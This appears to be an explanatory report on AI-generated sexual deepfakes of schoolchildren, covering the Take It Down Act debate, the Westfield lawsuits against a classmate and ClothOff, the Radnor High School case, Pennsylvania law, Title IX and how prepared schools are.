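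The Act may encourage platforms to remove too much. A platform that leaves up an image it should have removed risks a fine, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected. Platforms have 48 hours to decide, so deleting is the safe choice. Someone could use a false request to remove a news photograph, a work of art or legal adult content. Automated filters could add to the errors; Axios notes that earlier systems for detecting sexual images also blocked breastfeeding guides. Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, adds that the Act's wording is ambiguous and its exceptions are too few.

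In the notes to its podcast episode *This Is It. The Deepfake Reckoning*, 404 Media expected AI and social media companies to tighten their rules sharply, and warned that they might go too far and affect all users. This is a prediction about companies more than a judgment on the Act. In *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind*, 404 Media argued that lawmakers also overlook the second person in many deepfakes, usually a porn performer whose body appears under someone else's face.

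Supporters reply that delay is the greater danger. Souras argues that a parent should not need an outside organisation to get an image of a child removed, and that technology companies should take it down immediately. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, defends the Act as a way to protect minors from exploitation and extortion. Others take positions in between. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, warned of risks to privacy and speech but called the law significant. Branum (2025) argues in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that platforms should do more than the Act's bare minimum.

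Supporters have the better argument in the school cases because a fake nude of a 14-year-old is never lawful, so a platform can't delete a lawful one by mistake. The critics' examples involve other people's images, but platforms handle both through the same request process. Figures on how many removed images were lawful would help settle the matter, and penalizing knowingly false requests would address part of the objection without slowing removal for children.

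Bans on the tools themselves raise a separate constitutional problem. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but considers the law so broad that it is probably unconstitutional.

### Suing the classmate and the company

On February 2, 2024, shortly after learning that there would be no local charges, the girl from Westfield sued her classmate in federal court as "Jane Doe". The Manis are not part of the case. According to Moen, she asked for $150,000 for each time the boy shared the images. A judge soon ordered him not to view or share any nude images of her, reveal her identity or delete data from his phone and computer.

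Vogt told Indicator that his client had at first mainly wanted to find out what had happened and which images existed. That was difficult because her suit relied partly on federal child-pornography statutes, so people who knew the answers could invoke their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves. Confidentiality limits what Vogt can say about the case, and its outcome is not public.

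In October 2025 the same girl, by then 17, sued the operator of ClothOff, the site she says the boy used. Fox News' *Teen girl sues AI company ClothOff over fake nude images* reports that a Yale Law School professor, several students and a trial attorney filed the case for her. The defendants are a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Belarus whom the complaint describes as the site's developers.

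The central claim, according to Mealey's *Minor Sues Over ClothOff AI That Turns Images Into 'Hyperrealistic' Porn* (2025), is that ClothOff lacks the safeguards needed to prevent users from creating CSAM and nonconsensual intimate imagery. Vogt also sees grounds in product liability, the law on defective or dangerous products. The complaint also alleges that several other nudify services run on ClothOff's software. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, it could show which services supply software to others. The girl wants the court to shut the site down and make its owners delete all the images.

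ClothOff says it is "technically impossible" to use its service to make CSAM and that it blocks attempts to process images of minors. The company did not reply when CBS News asked for evidence of a similar claim in 2024.

The lawsuit is hard to pursue because the defendants are abroad. A plaintiff normally has to deliver a lawsuit to the defendants before a court can rule against them, and TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight* reported in about January 2026 that even finding them had been hard. If they never respond, the court could rule by default, but a US judgment has little direct force in Belarus. Both major app stores have removed ClothOff and most social platforms have banned it, but it was still operating.

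The DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill, would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue those responsible. Francesca Mani is campaigning for it, and in June 2026 NCOSE was still urging the House to support it. The bill would give future plaintiffs a clearer claim than Jane Doe had in 2024, but it would not make an overseas operator easier to reach. New Jersey 101.5 reported in early 2026 that Doe's family was still fighting the ClothOff case, and no ruling has come to light since.

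## Radnor High School: a case that came after new laws

By 2025 most US states had passed laws on AI-generated CSAM. But Maiberg (2025) warned in *No One Knows How to Deal With 'Student-on-Student' AI CSAM* that schools, parents, police and the laws were not ready for students who make such images of each other. The 404 Media article reports on a Stanford University study.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* draws on interviews with 52 people, documents from four public school districts and a classification of state laws by content. The researchers counted 38 states with laws on AI-generated CSAM, but found that legislators had not expected many offenders to be students and had made no provision for them. Some legislators have since proposed treating a student's use of a nudify app on a classmate as cyberbullying.

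Schools were generally not discussing the risks of nudify apps with students, and some handled incidents badly. One provider of training for schools knew of many crisis plans for shootings but had never heard of one for a nudify incident, though this is one person's experience and not a count of schools. Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a policy brief from the same project, lists two victims and one teacher among the interviewees and notes that no school leader agreed to an interview. The study therefore provides more evidence about how school responses looked from outside than about why administrators acted as they did.

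The study is also not fully independent of 404 Media, because it cites several of the site's stories. Its claim that app stores and social media ads make the apps seem legitimate to children is based partly on that reporting. The interviews and the school documents the researchers obtained through public records requests are separate evidence.

### What happened in December 2025

Radnor High School is a highly ranked public school near Philadelphia with just over 1,000 students. When its case arose, Pennsylvania already had criminal laws on AI-generated sexual images, and the district had policies on bullying, harassment and sexual violence. Cole (2026) investigated the case for 404 Media in *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*, using interviews with parents and emails between parents and school staff.

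According to Cole, a ninth-grade boy spent $250 on a subscription to an app from Apple's App Store. He allegedly used it to put the faces of five girls in his grade, all aged 14 or 15, onto nude bodies in sexual videos, and sent the videos to friends. Parents say boys had been showing the images at school lunch tables for weeks. The girls heard about them on the night of December 3, and someone contacted Safe2Say, Pennsylvania's anonymous tip line for threats and bullying. By 8 a.m. the next day, it seemed to the girls that the whole school knew.

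O'Halloran (2026), in *Mom, they think I'm lying*, reports that school officials said the tip line received two calls, and that parents sent a group email to the principal and a guidance counselor. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates* (2026) dates the first messages to December 2, a day earlier than Cole does.

No parent Cole interviewed had seen the videos, according to TWiT's *How Deepfake Apps Are Fueling a New Wave of Harm in Schools*, a summary of a podcast interview with her. Snapchat messages disappear automatically, and students had deleted other material. Police told parents that the boy's phone no longer contained the app or any videos.

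How far the videos travelled is therefore uncertain. One copy of Cole's article describes the videos themselves as spreading from school to school, but Pixel Envy's *‘How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart’* quotes a version in which only "word of the videos" spread. The second wording fits the evidence better, since the public record contains no confirmed copy of the videos.

### The parents' account and the official one

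The parents dispute much of what the district and the police have said about the case. The table lists the main points as The Philadelphia Inquirer and O'Halloran report them.

| Point | Parents | District or police |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the videos | Boys told the girls that the videos were pornographic | An app made photographs appear to "move and dance" |
| Interviews at school | A male assistant principal questioned girls alone, although parents had asked the school to contact them first | The district said it handles all student matters with care and sensitivity |
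| Search for evidence | Police did not subpoena the app or any social media company | The police chief declined to comment |
| Circulation | Without those records, nobody could know | Investigators found no evidence that anyone had shared the images |
| Support | The school offered little beyond ways to avoid the boys | The girls had access to a counselor and a social worker |

The official account is weakest on the first point. In December the principal, Joseph MacNamara, wrote to families about "concerns and rumors" (Worthington, 2025, *Radnor High School alerts families to 'inappropriate' AI video depicting students*). The police chief, Chris Flanagan, also spoke of a "rumor mill" and said his department had no copy of the video (O'Halloran, 2025, *New details about reported AI-generated video of Radnor High School students*).

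According to CBS News' *A juvenile was charged in an AI-generated image case in Radnor Township*, the district told families on January 16 that no evidence shared with police had depicted "anything inappropriate or any other related crime", and the police announced charges against a juvenile a week later. The police described the case as an investigation into possible "non-consensual sexualized imagery of numerous juveniles".

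The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because police never recovered a video. But a parent who read only the first would have concluded that nothing serious had happened. The district said police co-wrote the message, so the district is not solely responsible for the wording. Flanagan declined to explain the discrepancy.

Police told parents that the boy admitted making videos of the girls dancing in swimwear, but nothing more explicit. The parents did not believe that this was all he had made. The Tech Transparency Project, whose findings Pixel Envy quotes, later tested the same app and got nude images. Saving them required a paid subscription, which the boy had. The test shows that the app could produce what the girls had heard about, a possibility the phrase "move and dance" did not convey, but it does not prove what the boy made.

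The school also offered to let the girls leave class early and eat lunch alone. Cole reports that this isolated them further from their classmates and lessons, and one mother told Cole that her daughter had been asking for weeks to come home early. The Stanford researchers recommend academic accommodations for victims, and some girls may welcome leaving class early. But with this as their main protection, the girls have to give up part of their school day to avoid the boys.

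### The charge and the missing evidence

Local reporting confirms that the charge was harassment. KYW Newsradio's *Radnor parents demand change to district policy* attributes the charge to the Delaware County District Attorney's Office, while other outlets attribute it to the police. TWiT calls it "summary harassment", which would make it the least serious grade of offence in Pennsylvania law. The grade is less certain than the charge, because none of the local reports gives it and TWiT labels its text as AI-generated and human-reviewed.

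Neither the police nor the district attorney's office has explained why the boy did not face a more serious charge. The most likely reason is that investigators had no images. To prove an offence involving sexual images of a minor, a prosecutor would normally need to show what the images depicted. The evidence at Radnor was what other students said they had seen and the boy's admission to something milder.

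Two other Pennsylvania cases support this explanation. In the Council Rock School District, boys reported fake nudes of classmates to a middle school principal in March 2025. According to parents, the school waited five days to call the police. Radnor says it contacted police and child-welfare authorities the same day it spoke with families. Yet the Council Rock investigation got much further, because police subpoenaed Snapchat. Parents say the records yielded images of 11 victims and led police to a second boy. Police charged both boys with unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor, and parents say a juvenile court found both delinquent, the juvenile equivalent of a conviction.

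The other case is Lancaster Country Day School, a private school where students made fake nudes of nearly 50 girls. Two teenagers admitted to making images and faced sentencing on 56 charges, according to WHYY's *‘Real world consequences’*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned ‘nonconsensual use of generative AI’* (2026) reports that a court gave them probation in March 2026 and ordered them to pay $12,000 in restitution.

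If the parents are right that police never sent a subpoena at Radnor, investigators did not use the method that had worked in Council Rock nine months earlier. A subpoena might still have produced nothing if the company had not kept the relevant records.

### What Pennsylvania's laws covered

Pennsylvania's 2024 law explicitly made it a crime to make or distribute AI-generated CSAM. It was due to take effect in late December 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the Lancaster district attorney described possession and distribution as felonies. In 2025 Governor Josh Shapiro signed another law penalizing people who use AI to produce "forged digital likenesses" of others without consent.

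Because the 2024 law covers making an image, prosecutors in Pennsylvania do not have to prove that anyone shared it, as they would under the federal Take It Down Act. In principle, this suited the Radnor case well. The state was also charging adults over such material. Cole mentions a man who faced more than 30 felony counts in 2025, but in his case, unlike the Radnor one, investigators had the files, having found over two dozen AI-generated ones on his phone.

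The Lancaster case also suggests that the law was not the main obstacle at Radnor. Police were investigating in Lancaster in the summer of 2024, before the new law took effect, so the charges there presumably rested on older offences. Of these three school cases, the one with the most charges came before the new law and the one with the lightest known charge came after it.

The laws also did not specify how schools should respond. Lancaster prosecutors declined to charge the school for failing to report the images to police, citing a loophole in the state's rules for mandatory reporters. In November 2025 the state Senate unanimously passed a bill to close it by requiring school staff and other mandatory reporters to report AI-generated explicit images of minors as child abuse. The bill was still advancing in May 2026. Such a requirement would have settled the argument between administrators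 and a detective at Issaquah, but it would have changed less at Radnor, where the district says it reported promptly. The Radnor parents objected mainly to the interviews, the messages to families and the treatment of the girls at school, which no criminal statute governs.

### Off-campus conduct and Title IX

The district told parents that the incident had happened off campus, and that this limited what it could do. The parents replied that the harm was at school. One mother told Cole that her daughter "would not know this other boy if they were not in school together".

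The district had reason to investigate before calling the matter off-campus. If boys showed the images at lunch tables, as parents say, part of the misconduct happened in the school building. The boy also wrote to friends that he was messaging them about the app from a school-issued device. Neither point shows that he made the videos at school, and the lunch-table claim comes only from parents.

Two separate rules are involved, one of which concerns ordinary discipline. A board member quoted in FOX 29's *Radnor Township School District considers new rules after AI-generated images of students* said that under the Supreme Court's standard, a school can act on off-campus conduct that substantially disrupts the school environment. The member argued that conduct meets that test when a student cannot walk the hallways or sit in class without facing its consequences. This seems right for Radnor,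 where people across the school were talking about the videos by 8 a.m.

The other rule comes from Title IX, the US federal law against sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money. It can require those schools to act on sexual harassment. Parents said the district should have opened a Title IX investigation itself, but it told them to file their own complaints. The district's revised harassment policy commits it to investigating conduct "in the district's education program or activity". People could dispute whether that wording covers a video made at home, even when its effects at school are obvious. The public record does not show that any agency or court has ruled on whether Radnor broke Title IX.

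### How Radnor changed its policies

On April 21, 2026, the school board banned the use of AI to create, modify, distribute or solicit sexualized or intimate content involving another person without consent, and classified it as sexual harassment. Enforcement off campus was left to later regulations. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district is looking to enlist outside experts* (2026) describes the rules that administrators presented two weeks later:

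- The district has authority over off-campus behaviour that "materially and substantially disrupts the operations of the school".
- Administrators will consider who should be present at an interview, given the student's age, sex and background and the issues under investigation.

Jannie Lau, who chairs the board's policy committee, said it would be "extremely rare" for such conduct not to affect the school's operations. Under that interpretation, the district could no longer easily dismiss a similar case because it happened off campus. Lau also proposed hiring an outside law firm for Title IX investigations, because the district's usual lawyer might have an interest in siding with the district.

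A mother of one of the girls welcomed the changes but said they would not prevent another poor administrative response. She wanted the Title IX coordinator and central administrators to hear about any report immediately. Her criticism is fair, because the new rules are much clearer about what students may not do than about what staff must do in the first hours. A requirement to consider who sits in on an interview is weaker than a requirement to call a parent first. The district planned to have outside professionals start reviewing its policies and practices in the summer.

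### Prosecution, school discipline and restorative justice

The best argument for involving the police and the juvenile courts is that schools cannot gather the evidence. Radnor's principal told one family that the school had no authority over students' phones, and only police could have obtained the Snapchat records in Council Rock. An outside investigation also reduces the risk that a school will protect itself. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer for Council Rock parents, accused the district of "protecting the institution" and said it agreed to transfer the two boys only after receiving formal demand letters.

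Supporters of prosecution also hope that it deters others. Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil liberties online, says in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026) that students who know they could face the police might be less inclined to make the images. She presents this as a hope rather than a research finding. TWiT's summary likewise warns that a minor penalty like the one at Radnor sends potential offenders a dangerous message.

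The first argument against relying on prosecution is that the offenders are young. Legislators wrote many of these laws without children in mind, and a felony is a severe charge for a 14-year-old. The Stanford researchers found that children may know the practice is wrong but assume it is legal, since otherwise "there wouldn't be an app for it". The Radnor messages are consistent with this finding. A friend warned the boy how his parents would react if they found out, and the published exchange doesn't mention the police.

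Prosecution can also be slow. WHYY dates the Lancaster incident to 2023, and the court passed sentence in 2026, when a student who was in ninth grade at the time of the incident would have been close to graduating. School discipline can separate students within days, but a school that acts alone may punish the wrong student or miss a second one who was involved.

Restorative practice is meant to come afterwards. Jeff Wardle, a high school principal in Illinois, told Banerji about "reentry meetings", where a suspended student and those affected talk before they share a classroom again. Wardle would use restorative practice even when the police are involved, so he does not present it as a substitute for an investigation.

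These approaches conflict less than they appear to in the debate, provided they happen in the right order. Police need to come first because the evidence can disappear overnight. Meanwhile, the school can separate the students and support the girls without waiting for a charge. A restorative meeting makes sense only later, once the facts are reasonably clear, and only if the girl wants it. The facts at Radnor never became clear, which would also have made an honest conversation about the harm difficult.

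Juvenile prosecution is also milder than the word "felony" suggests. The Lancaster teenagers received probation in a case involving hundreds of images, and the Council Rock charge was for an offence that applies only to minors. So Pennsylvania prosecutors have options between charging a student with harassment and treating them like an adult offender, as long as police secure the evidence.

### How prepared schools are

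As a baseline, a 2024 CDT survey found that 60% of teachers had not heard of their school or district sharing procedures for real or deepfake intimate images, 404 Media reported at the time. Some of those schools may have had a policy, but it would not help much if teachers had never heard of it. Students knew even less, with only 19% saying their school had explained what deepfakes are and 15% saying it had explained whom to tell, according to Education Week (2024).

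In September 2024 the EdWeek Research Center surveyed more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders, and over half said they had received poor training on deepfakes or none (Education Week, 2024). Maiberg cites a 2024 survey of teachers and principals in which 56% had received no training at all. If this is the same survey, Maiberg slightly overstates the result, because Education Week's "over half" includes people who had some training.

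Two years later, many educators were still not well versed in the risks, according to new EdWeek Research Center data that Banerji (2026) reported in November in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*. By then the Take It Down Act was fully in force and some states had gone further. Illinois, for example, had directed all schools to cover deepfakes in their cyberbullying policies. Daniel Krause, a principal there, said his district's new definition would prevent arguments that the existing rules did not apply.

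Educators also disagree about how much to tell students. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies AI-generated CSAM, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a warning about nudify apps could cause some children "to make a beeline for it". For the same reason, the Stanford study takes no position on such lessons. But Pfefferkorn thinks the publicity around sexualized images from Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, may now make teaching the subject the better choice. Schools can tell students whom to go to, and promise not to punish those who report, without naming any apps.
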